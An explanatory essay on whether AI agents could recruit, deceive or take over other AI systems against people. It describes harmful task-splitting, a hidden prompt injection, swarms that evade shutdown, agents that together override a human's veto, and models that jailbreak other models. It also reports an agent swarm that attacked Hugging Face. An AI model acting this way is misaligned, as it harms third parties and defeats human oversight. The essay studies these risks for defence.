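# Whether a capable AI could use other AI systems as tools against human interests

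## What it means for one AI to use another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, to work through the many steps of a task. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, often with one agent assigning work to the others. Some researchers worry that a capable AI could use the other agents in its group, or AI systems elsewhere, against people. It might give these systems harmful work, deceive them, take them over or control something they need. Most use of one AI by another is ordinary and useful, so judging this worry requires some care about what counts as "using" another AI.

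OpenAI's developer documentation gives a simple example. A programmer asks a model to have three agents review a proposed software change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The model starts three more copies of itself, assigns each a part of the review, waits for their findings, resolves any conflicts between them and returns one prioritized list of problems. The agent that divides and assigns the work is called the orchestrator, and the agents it assigns work to are called subagents. The orchestrator can send its subagents further messages, give them more work or interrupt them. Subagents can also start their own subagents. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the number of layers or the total number of subagents in a run, though by default no more than three are active at once.

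Companies build systems this way because groups of agents do better on some jobs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that runs on Claude models. A single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, failed to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while an orchestrator with subagents found the answers. On Anthropic's internal test, the group outscored the single agent by 90.2%. But early orchestrators started 50 subagents for simple questions. When an orchestrator gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Those were mid-2025 models, but the problem is general. An AI with bad aims would also need other agents to understand what it is asking them to do before they could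 help.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) points out that delegation is now a default feature of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper also notes an economic incentive to pass work to cheaper, weaker models. One drawback it identifies is that once an orchestrator has split a job, no single agent has the full context of every part.

### Agents and the people they act for

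The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in a brief on agent security. Its working definition is a system that pursues goals for a user with the help of outside tools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line is blurry. Exactly where the line falls matters less here than the fact that an agent can do things, such as send an email or delete a file, while a plain chatbot can only write about them.

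An instance is one running copy of a model. Training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is easy, so developers can spread the cost over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues observe. This makes the phrase "other AIs" slightly ambiguous. The three code reviewers in OpenAI's example run on the same model as their orchestrator, but they still count as other agents because each has its own assignment and receives its own material, and one may refuse to do something that another would do.

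A principal is the person, organisation or AI on whose behalf an agent acts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) allows for principals that are "human or artificial". *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. When one Claude instance directs others, it acts as an operator or user towards each of them. These subagents are not its principals, so what they send back counts as information, and the directing instance has no duty to follow any instructions it contains.

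A well-behaved subagent is supposed to take orders from another AI much as it would from a human employer. Anthropic compares the trust due to operators to an employee's relative but not unconditional trust in a manager. An employee will follow reasonable instructions without being given reasons, but will refuse to break the law or cause serious harm. The arrangement could hardly work otherwise, but it means that an orchestrator gone wrong would start with considerable legitimate authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines proper delegation as assigning tasks along with authority, responsibility and accountability. In practice, that authority often takes the form of passwords, accounts and permission to spend money.

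The first safeguard against a harmful order is the model's refusal to carry out requests it judges harmful. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), models obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into categories "that require refusal or safe completion". There are two well-known ways around this safeguard, which people often confuse. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request that its training taught it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent then follows them as if its principal had given them. An injection changes whom the agent obeys rather than what it is willing to do, so the instruction itself may look entirely harmless ("forward this file to the accountant"). According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025),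 the success rate of prompt-injection attacks has fallen as training against them has improved.

### Four ways of using another AI

The simplest way for one AI to use another is to assign it work. A travel-booking agent, for example, might give one subagent the flights, another the hotel and a third the visa rules. A harmful use can look almost the same. Suppose an orchestrator wants to find out where a particular woman will be alone on Thursday evening. It asks one subagent for her employer's opening hours, another for the timetable of her running club and a third for a map of the streets between the two. Each request seems innocent because no subagent sees the context that would give it reason to refuse. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents also tend to assume that somebody has approved a request from further up the chain, which makes such misuse easier.

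One AI can also deceive or persuade another. Suppose two people have their AI agents negotiate the price of a used car, and the seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that someone else has already offered more. If there is no such offer, this is deception, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines in its glossary as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. If the offer is real, this is persuasion, and it is proper. Either way, the buyer's agent still works for the buyer under the same instructions, but it now acts on beliefs that the seller's agent chose for it.

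Taking over another agent's instructions or access is a cruder method. Suppose an email assistant opens a message written by a stranger's sales agent. The last line, in white text on a white background, instructs any AI that reads it to forward the ten most recent invoices, and the assistant does so. This is a prompt injection written by an AI. The sales agent could get the same result by obtaining the assistant's password or editing the file that holds the assistant's standing instructions. With the password, it can use the assistant's access directly, without involving the assistant's judgement.

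An AI can also control something that other agents need. Suppose one agent in an office manages bookings for the only large meeting room. The agents that plan everybody's meetings have to go through it, so it can shape what they do by granting or withholding slots, even if they disagree with its reasons. The same applies to computing time, money, data or the right to approve a purchase. This kind of control requires hardly any communication. Schroeder de Witt's definition of a multi-agent system allows for agents that affect each other by modifying a shared environment, with no direct channel between them. OpenAI's documentation advises developers to prefer a single agent where several would contend over the same changeable resource. That advice concerns efficiency, but an agent could exploit the same dependence on a shared resource.

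These ways overlap. An orchestrator that gives a subagent a false reason for an assignment is both assigning and deceiving. The distinction still matters because different defences stop them. A strong disposition to refuse helps against harmful assignments but not against a stolen password, and good password security doesn't protect against lies.

### Whose interests

"Against human interests" covers harm to users, operators and third parties. Users may lose money or privacy when a personal assistant works against them. Operators are the companies or individuals who run the agents, pay for their computing time and are responsible for what they do. An agent that sets fifty subagents to work on a project of its own has harmed its operator even if it causes no other harm. Third parties are everyone else, such as the woman with the running club, the owner of a server that agents break into, and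 the customers whose records were on it.

The interests of these groups can conflict, so disobedience is not the same as harm. An agent that refuses to help its user stalk someone acts against the user's wishes to protect a third party, and that doesn't count as working against human interests. Driving a hard bargain doesn't count either. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. Harm counts if the people affected could fairly object to it, even if it isn't deliberate. Whether current models have intentions in the full sense is a hard question, but the answer doesn't change how badly people are harmed.

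### Who is directing whom

Reports of AI systems "ganging up" tend to mix three different situations. In the first, a human directs an AI that directs others. For example, a thief tells an orchestrator to rob a bank's customers, and the orchestrator divides the work among subagents. The AIs are the thief's tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would classify this as malicious use. In the second, an AI directs others to do harm when no human has asked for it. This is a form of misalignment, a model's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. In the third, agents cause harm together though none of them directs the rest.

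The last kind is the least intuitive. Hammond and colleagues, who sort such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, built a small demonstration of it. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers arranged the clash themselves, so the results don't show how often such failures happen on real roads. But each agent did what it had learned to do, and neither used the other. Collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that their principals did not want, can also happen without a leader. For example, two agents whose job is to check each other's work might gradually start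 approving everything. A swarm, meaning a large number of agents that work on a shared aim and exchange messages, may have one leader, several or none. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example of a swarm.

An outside observer can find it hard to tell the situations apart. Someone who sees an orchestrator order ten subagents to probe a company's servers cannot tell whether a person asked for this without seeing the orchestrator's own instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists among its hazards that agents spread their reasoning and decisions across many separate contexts, so no single record contains all of them.

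In a common borderline case, a human sets a legitimate goal, such as a high score on a test, and the agent finds a harmful way to reach it that involves other agents. It seems right to attribute the harm to the AI, since the human didn't prompt it, while remembering that it served a goal the human had set. Recruiting other agents without being told to is not in itself a sign of trouble. OpenAI's documentation, for example, gives developers a ready-made instruction that turns on "proactive" delegation, under which the model starts subagents whenever they would make the work materially faster or better.

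### Compliance, initiative, added harm

Readers can ask three questions about any evidence on this subject: whether other AIs go along with such use (compliance), whether an AI starts it without prompting (initiative), and whether using other AIs makes the harm greater than what the AI could have done alone (added harm). Added harm resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and technologies already pose, but it compares one agent with helpers to the same agent without them.

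A yes on initiative, compliance or added harm does not imply a yes on the others. Suppose a researcher instructs an orchestrator to have a subagent delete a company's security logs, and the subagent does so. This shows compliance but not initiative, since the idea was the researcher's. There may also be no added harm, because in OpenAI's system every agent in the tree has access to the same tools, so the orchestrator could have deleted the logs itself. Suppose instead that the researcher gives the orchestrator an innocent task, and the orchestrator decides on its own that the logs are in the way and tells the subagent to delete them. If the subagent refuses, there is initiative without compliance. For added harm, the subagent would have to contribute something the orchestrator lacked, such as a password, a specialised skill, a willingness to do what the orchestrator itself would refuse, or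 the capacity to do more work at once. A thousand agents could delete logs at a thousand companies in the same minute, while one agent working through the list would probably not get to finish.

Each question also needs its own kind of test. Compliance is the easiest to study, because an experimenter can write the harmful request and count the refusals. To test initiative, the experimenter has to set an ordinary task, wait to see whether the bad behaviour appears, and then show that nothing in the set-up hinted at it. Testing for added harm requires a comparison with a lone agent, which is hard to make fair because a group may outdo a single agent largely by using more computing power. The experimenter therefore has to give the lone agent the same amount. Anthropic reported that its groups of agents used about 15 times as much text, measured in tokens, as an ordinary chat, compared with about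 4 times for agents generally. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the amount of text alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

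## Theoretical arguments for and against

The oldest reason to expect an AI to look for helpers is that agents with different goals may need many of the same things. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so agents that want quite different things may all resist shutdown. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) sets out a fuller list that Bostrom gave later: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Philosophers call such goals instrumental because an agent pursues them for the sake of something else. They can be far larger than the goal they serve. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that an agent that wanted only to play the best possible chess might try to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

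Other AI systems can supply much of what an ambitious agent lacks, including labour, passwords and computing power that someone else pays for. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) concludes that an agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, and so more likely to try to influence or coerce other agents into helping.

The argument from instrumental goals gives an agent a reason to recruit other AI systems on its own initiative, but it doesn't show that any actual model would act on that reason, and it works only for some goals. Drexler argues that instrumental goals are useful when the final goal is open-ended and lies in the future. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so seeking extra computers would waste resources. Developers can also train away such off-task behaviour. Drexler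 thinks nearly all practical tasks have, or could have, similar limits on scope and duration.

The objection from limited goals weakens when an agent gets stuck. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a limited task, a cybersecurity evaluation, and according to Anderson they seem to have sought out other agents mainly after failing to make progress. A limited goal limits how much help is worth having, but that amount can still be substantial. Drexler himself acknowledges that some tasks people might well assign have no such limit. His example is a system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

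### What can go wrong in a group

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when the two simulated drivers pulled over to opposite sides. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as examples. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, such as in markets.

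In Hammond and colleagues' scheme, an AI that threatens another agent into helping it falls under conflict, and one whose helpers knowingly go along falls under collusion. A deceived helper fits neither category very well, since it doesn't know what it is cooperating with. The scheme's list of seven risk factors, which can produce any of its three types of failure, is more useful for that case. One factor is information asymmetry, which lets an agent mislead others that don't know what it knows. Another is network effects, in which a small change in one agent spreads to those connected to it. Schroeder de Witt gives jailbreaks and poisoned data as examples, and adds that an attacker is harder to oversee when it disperses its activity over many agents. Hammond and colleagues also count the danger of similar agents all failing at once as a network effect.

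Two further factors concern the harm that groups can do by working together effectively. Emergent agency occurs when a group acquires goals or capabilities that no member has. Multi-agent security covers new kinds of attack, such as swarm attacks and the large-scale manipulation of people or agents. The other three factors are selection pressures, where training or customers' choices favour bad dispositions; destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops; and problems of commitment and trust, which include threats.

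Hammond and colleagues' list of factors describes what could happen but doesn't estimate how often. They say that the factors may overlap and that there may be others. They wrote in early 2025, when they could still describe groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. Delegation is now a default feature of the main coding agents, so researchers can check more of the list against real systems.

### Whether swarms grow more ambitious

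Emergent agency could lead a group to pursue something bigger than its members set out to do. Anderson expects this of rogue swarms, and credits the core of the argument to Hu and Mallen's post on the takeover risk from swarms of agents. He describes three processes, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

Agents that can finish their work alone don't need others, so the agents that start a swarm will tend to be those with goals they can't achieve alone. As models improve, agents will need help with fewer ordinary tasks, and a growing share of those that still need it will have very ambitious goals.

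Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a thousand has an ambitious goal it can never reach alone, and that the other 999 have ordinary tasks and look for help only when they get stuck, which happens 2% of the time. About 20 ordinary agents then look for help for every ambitious one, so ambitious agents make up about 5% of those looking. If a better generation of models gets stuck on ordinary tasks only 0.1% of the time, the ambitious share rises to about half, because fewer ordinary agents need help. The number of ambitious agents looking for help stays the same. How swarms form is therefore a reason to expect the typical rogue swarm to be more ambitious in future, but not to expect more ambitious swarms overall. For ambitious swarms to become more common, better models would also have to be better recruiters or have ambitious goals more often.

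The attack on Hugging Face fits half of this account. The agents looked for each other after getting stuck, as the mechanism predicts, but they were stuck on a test. An agent can get stuck even on a modest goal if the task is too hard for it or it lacks the necessary permissions.

Once the swarm exists, its goals may drift. If its members occasionally pick up new goals, those with more ambitious ones will want more influence and try harder to convert the rest, so ambitious goals should win out over time. Anderson calls this part more speculative and concedes that the Hugging Face swarm doesn't support it, since the agents kept to an unambitious goal tied to their own evaluation. One short-lived swarm can't refute a claim about long-run tendencies. But an agent that tries harder to spread its goal doesn't necessarily succeed more often, because adopting an ambitious goal also requires more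 of an agent. A helper that would share a trick for passing a test may refuse to seize a data centre. Anderson lists this among the open questions, along with how strongly goals can spread between agents at all. He reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied such spread in 2026 and found the risk easy to mitigate for now, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

If developers keep shutting swarms down, on purpose or by accident, selection will leave those that hide well and start again. OpenAI, for example, cleared the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson infers that the surviving swarms will also be more ambitious. This doesn't follow, because an agent can be very persistent about something small, as the agents that rebuilt the message board seem to have been.

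Selection also requires survivors to pass on their traits, which living things do through heredity. Agents could do it through files that one group leaves for the next, or through training data, since accounts of the attack will almost certainly end up in the text that developers use to train future models. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect but thinks that repeated incidents could make swarms more likely with each generation of models.

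Formation is the most plausible of the three, because it requires only that agents look for help when they need it. Drift and selection would matter more in swarms that ran for weeks or months.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

People may hope to stop a group of AI systems, whatever its goals, by relying on each member's corrigibility, which is its willingness to accept human oversight and let people modify it or switch it off. Researchers have long recognised that corrigibility has to extend to any new agents a system creates, or the system could get around its own shutdown by building a successor. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that each accept correction when alone may not accept it when they are together.

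The proof builds on the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). The agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve or veto the action, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose it estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits and the human vetoes the action whenever it is bad, making the outcome worth 0, the average is 5. Waiting therefore serves the agent's own goal better, so nobody has to force it to wait.

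Real people sometimes veto good actions and approve bad ones. Agrawal and colleagues model a human whose probability of approving an action rises with the action's true value, and use a number β to measure how erratic this human is. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent prefers to defer to the human exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). It therefore defers when its uncertainty is large enough relative to how far μ is from zero and how unreliable the human is. With σ and β both set to 1, it defers when μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

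In an example with two agents, each is in charge of one advertising campaign at the same firm, and one marketing manager can veto either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. If the other agent is switched off, each slightly prefers asking the manager, which is worth 0.49, to acting without asking, which is worth 0.48.

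When both agents are running, waiting carries a new risk. The manager might approve only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent believes would lose money. An agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign without the manager's approval. If both wait, the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, so joint waiting isn't stable. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, is for both to override the manager. By their own estimates, this leaves both worse off than if they had both waited. The first agent's expected payoff falls from 0.39 to −0.10, and the second's falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

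The problem arises because the campaigns share a budget. If their profits simply added up, the other campaign would contribute the same amount whatever the first agent chose, so it wouldn't affect the choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, a group of any size accepts correction if and only if each member does. But this result requires exact additivity. Suppose that running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, and that an agent waits unless its contribution exceeds a limit of 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will wait when alone, but will act once it expects the other to act, because its contribution rises to 0.55. An agent that expects only 0.1 will still wait. In this example, the failure occurs in agents that were already close to overriding the human, so a designer could guard against it by keeping agents well below the limit. Agrawal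 and colleagues report such failures under many other ways of combining the payoffs, and regard them as the norm.

The agents in this model all answer to one human, choose at the same moment, can't communicate and never update their beliefs. Communication might let them agree to wait, or let one mislead the others. They also calculate expected payoffs exactly, which language models don't do. No agent in the model uses another, so the result doesn't bear directly on compliance or initiative. It does show that testing agents one at a time can't establish that people will be able to correct the group.

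The result does suggest one way an AI could use others, though. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for their governments and 3 if both act. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Each system therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. An agent that wanted another to escape its government's control could achieve this without giving orders, just by convincing the other system that it was about to act itself.

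*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a formal argument that this risk can be reduced by design. It splits an agent's objective into five strictly ranked parts: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves a guarantee for agents that work over many steps and spawn other agents, even when training has taught them these values only approximately. This would help with an orchestrator and the subagents it creates. It would help less with a group of agents built by different companies to different designs, and nobody has shown that today's language models can have objectives of this form.

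Proofs of this kind, on either side, are sensitive to their assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines a related model in which an AI learns what a human wants by working with them. It varies the assumptions that they interact only once, that the human is rational and that giving feedback places no burden on the human. Minor changes to these assumptions produced an agent that no longer accepted correction.

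### Why recruiting might fail

The arguments so far concern why an AI might want helpers, or why groups are hard to control. They mostly leave open whether the helpers would agree. An AI seeking helpers has to tell another agent something about what it wants, and each message creates a record that a person might read. The other agent may also refuse or tell someone about the request.

An AI agent that reports a harmful plan can do more to stop it than one that only refuses to take part. If an AI asks 100 agents for help with a break-in and half of them refuse, it still has 50 helpers, which may be enough. But if one of the 100 reports the plan to somebody who takes it seriously, the people in charge can shut the whole operation down. The recruiter's main protection is to give each helper a harmless-looking piece of the plan, so that none has anything to report. However, helpers that don't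 know the aim can't use their own judgement in pursuing it.

A very capable AI might also decide that it needs no help. The formation argument supports this too, since a more capable agent can achieve more of its goals alone, and working alone avoids any risk of betrayal. Anderson cites Anthropic's finding that swarms discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents did when both processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and can tell each other what to look for. So the added harm from using other AIs probably depends on how much speed and coordination help with the task.

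Drexler's argument against collusion is broader. He holds that AI systems collude most easily when they are few, share a history and objectives, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and have a plan that works even if some don't join. Collusion is also easier if they all know these conditions hold. A later restatement of his argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds free communication to the list. He thinks good engineering produces the opposite conditions anyway. A careful designer would have several different systems propose answers and others criticise them, and any one of the critics could expose a deception. Each system would get only the information relevant to its task and would start each problem with no memory of the last. Drexler concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from a set of systems even if they trust none of them individually.

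The standard reply is that systems much smarter than people would notice that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do it that their designers hadn't foreseen. They wouldn't need similar goals, because agents can gain from a deal unless their aims are directly opposed. If they could predict each other's reasoning well enough, they might not even need to communicate. Drexler answers that systems this intelligent would also realise that some of the others were specialised critics and rivals, and that collusion was too risky. He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's complaint that the argument for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions. That complaint was fair in 2019, but it could also be made about confidence that critics would always defect. Neither side can settle the disagreement by reasoning alone, because it concerns machines that don't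 exist yet.

The more pressing problem for existing systems is that Drexler's argument is about what designers could build. He was writing about systems that answer questions, not agents that act in the world, and the groups now in use often look rather different from his. OpenAI's three code reviewers are copies of one model, in regular contact with their orchestrator. The Hugging Face swarm met most of his conditions for easy collusion because the agents ran on similar models, shared a message board, and could carry out the attack without every agent taking part. Only the large number of agents counted in his favour. In 2019 he expected larger numbers to make collusion harder, but the restatement says only that they can.

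### How independent the helpers are

The more helpers an AI approaches, the more likely at least one is to report the plan, provided they decide independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each helper has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of n helpers reports the plan is then 0.99 to the power n, which is about 90% for 10 helpers, 50% for 69, and less than 0.1% for 700.

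If the helpers are copies that always decide alike, either all of them report or none does, so the chance that none reports stays at 99% however many there are. Reality probably lies somewhere between this case and full independence. For example, whether a helper might report could depend mostly on something they all share, such as how the recruiter words its request. In nine cases out of ten, the wording is so bland that no helper would report it, and in the tenth, each helper has an independent 10% chance of reporting. Any single helper still reports 1% of the time.

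| Helpers | Silence if all decide independently | Silence if all decide alike | Silence if the shared wording matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 90% |
| 700 | 0.09% | 99% | 90% |

With shared wording, the chance of silence never falls below 90%, even with a million helpers. The dispute between those who expect AIs to unite against people and those who think it unlikely therefore depends largely on how independent the helpers' refusals and reports are. Drexler's diverse critics belong in the column where helpers decide independently. Copies of a single model are closer to the other columns but don't fully match them, because a model's output is partly random and each copy sees different material. A recruiter may also be able to find out easily how its copies will react, by asking one of them first or by considering how it would react itself.

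Anderson describes two ways agents' failures could become linked. Bad ideas may spread from agent to agent, as when the OpenAI agents cited their peers' attacks as a reason to continue. Or many agents may encounter the same trigger in a shared resource, such as a laboratory's code repository, and go wrong together without communicating. The agents would not need a secret long-term plan in either case. Training could add to the problem if it teaches agents to defer to one another, which OpenAI believes played an important part in the attack.

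As of late August 2026, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the Hugging Face swarm. If hundreds of ordinary agents had each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, it would have been very surprising for none to try. But the agents in the swarm weren't typical, because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Those that might have objected may never have seen it. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for the evaluations and used models with reduced refusals on cybersecurity. The lack of reports could mean that each agent was very unlikely to report or that their decisions were closely linked, and one incident isn't enough to determine which.

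Similarity can also work in people's favour. If developers trained a model to report such plans nearly every time, all its copies would tend to do the same, and a recruiter would struggle to find one that wouldn't report it. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. Testers who want to know how much protection many instances give have to put them in the same situation repeatedly and count how often all of them stay silent, rather than extrapolate from how often one instance reports.

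## Experiments on whether one AI can subvert or deceive another

Researchers can already test whether AI systems would go along with another AI's harmful scheme. They instruct one AI to attack others, or write its messages for it, and count how often the others give in. Because the attacker is following orders, these experiments are mainly evidence about whether AIs comply, and they reveal little about whether an AI would start such a scheme on its own. In some experiments, the attacker is an outside AI that persuades a model to break its rules. In others, it is a malicious agent working alongside the model or a source that deliberately gives it false information. Other experiments track an instruction or idea as it passes from one agent to the next.

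### Models that jailbreak other models

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) told four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to break the safeguards of nine other models. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received one of 70 harmful aims, in categories such as cybercrime and poisons, and general guidance on how to conduct the conversation. The target received no warning, only a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant. The two models then talked for ten turns without human help.

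Three models, two of which were also targets, scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their scores closely matched the models' scores. The researchers couldn't check whether all the guidance was correct, so a top score shows that a model was willing to write detailed guidance, but the guidance may not work.

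The reported success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests earned a 5 in at least one conversation. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, one for each pairing of four attackers with nine targets. Even if each conversation had only an independent one-in-ten chance of success, about 98% of requests would succeed at least once. Individual replies earned a 5 far less often, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. The 97.14% figure is still the relevant one for an AI that can choose which model to ask, because it needs only one that complies.

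Some targets complied far more often than others. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 63 of the 70 requests, GPT-4o to 43, o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to about a third, and Claude 4 Sonnet to two. The attackers also varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 63 requests and Grok 3 Mini on 61, but Qwen3 235B did so on only nine. It often revealed its tactics to the target or started defending the rules it was supposed to break.

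The conversations clearly made a difference, since the average harm score was below 0.5 when the researchers put the requests to the targets directly. Hagendorff and colleagues also conclude that the attacker's reasoning ability is essential, because DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, did badly as an attacker, with only four top scores in 900 replies. But in their results DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.885 on a sample of ten requests, while Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged 0.55 in the full experiment, which makes this conclusion less certain.

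They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking the safeguards of earlier, weaker ones. In the experiment, though, stronger models were not consistently better at attacking or at resisting attacks. Grok 3 Mini, a cut-down version of Grok 3, did far better as an attacker than Qwen3 235B, and Llama 3.1 70B, one of the oldest targets, resisted better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. How each developer trained its model to refuse probably matters more than capability, but the experiment included too few models to be sure.

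Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target. Like the other targets, it seldom wrote harmful guidance when the researchers asked for it directly, but as an attacker it got top-scoring guidance from other models on 50 of the requests. This suggests that a model may be able to get harmful guidance from other models that it would not write for a user. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini might also have written the guidance itself if it had received the attacker's instructions.

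The attacks were much less successful when the researchers added a fixed reminder to refuse harmful or escalating requests to every message the target received. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages then drew a top-scoring reply. The average of the highest scores fell from 4.02 to 2.55, but that still means the targets gave away some harmful material. The researchers did not measure whether the reminder also made models less helpful to ordinary users.

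### A corrupt member of the team

Most AI agents encounter other agents while working on the same team. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) used five simulated teams and corrupted one member at a time. Its test, BAD-ACTS, contains 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files, buying something without permission or putting a security flaw into code. The corrupt agent had to keep doing its normal job while getting another agent on the team to carry out the action.

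In the four teams with tools, each tool was available only to particular agents. For example, only the messaging agent could send messages. BAD-ACTS excluded cases where the corrupt agent could have carried out the action itself. Its successful attacks are therefore useful evidence of added harm as well as compliance, because the corrupt agent got other agents to do something it lacked the access to do alone. The tools were simulated, so the attacks did not affect real files.

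Success rates ranged from 40% for teams running on Qwen3 to 82% for those running on the larger of two Llama models. An action counted as a success if it worked with at least one team member in the corrupt role, so the chance that any particular corrupt agent would succeed was lower. The following figures are each team's published rates averaged over the eight models.

| Team | Who can message whom | Average success | Range across models |
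|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Everyone can message everyone | 74% | 53–95% |
| Financial articles | A hierarchy under a chief editor | 73% | 42–89% |
| Software development | All messages go through a chief executive | 68% | 30–90% |
| Debate | Agents speak in a fixed order | 51% | 13–74% |
| Personal assistant | All messages go through a planner | 50% | 12–75% |

Nöther and colleagues suggest that teams with a central agent or a fixed speaking order are safer than hierarchies. But the software team also had a central agent, and attacks on it succeeded almost as often as attacks on the hierarchy. Each team had its own task and tools, so the differences may come from those rather than from who can talk to whom. With Qwen3, attacks on the debate team succeeded 13% of the time and attacks on the travel team 95%, which suggests the task may matter a lot.

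Teams running on better models were often more vulnerable to the attack. Its success rate rose from 68% to 82% between the smaller and larger Llama models, and from 62% to 76% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. Better models aren't necessarily easier to fool, though. The corrupt agent always ran on the same model as its colleagues, so a better model also made a better manipulator, and the colleagues may have been more competent at carrying out the harmful action once they had agreed. Separating these effects would require pairing strong attackers with weak teams and weak attackers with strong ones.

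As a defence, the researchers added a guardian agent that read the messages between the other agents and stopped the whole run if it detected an attack. This reduced successful attacks by 63% for a Mistral model and 55% for the larger Llama, but only 27% for GPT-4.1. If the 27% reduction applies to the overall rate, attacks on GPT-4.1 teams would still succeed about 55% of the time. The guardian didn't noticeably harm honest teams, whose plans scored 3.67 out of 5 with it and 3.56 without it.

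The corrupt colleague was also more effective than a fixed prompt injection. Across the six models that faced all three attacks, the colleague succeeded in 61% of cases on average, compared with 52% for a crude injection added to the user's request and 35% for one hidden in a tool's output. Unlike a fixed text, an agent can respond to what its colleagues do. But some of the colleague's advantage may come from the scoring, because it could succeed from any of several positions in the team. The tool-output test also left out the debate team, which had no tools.

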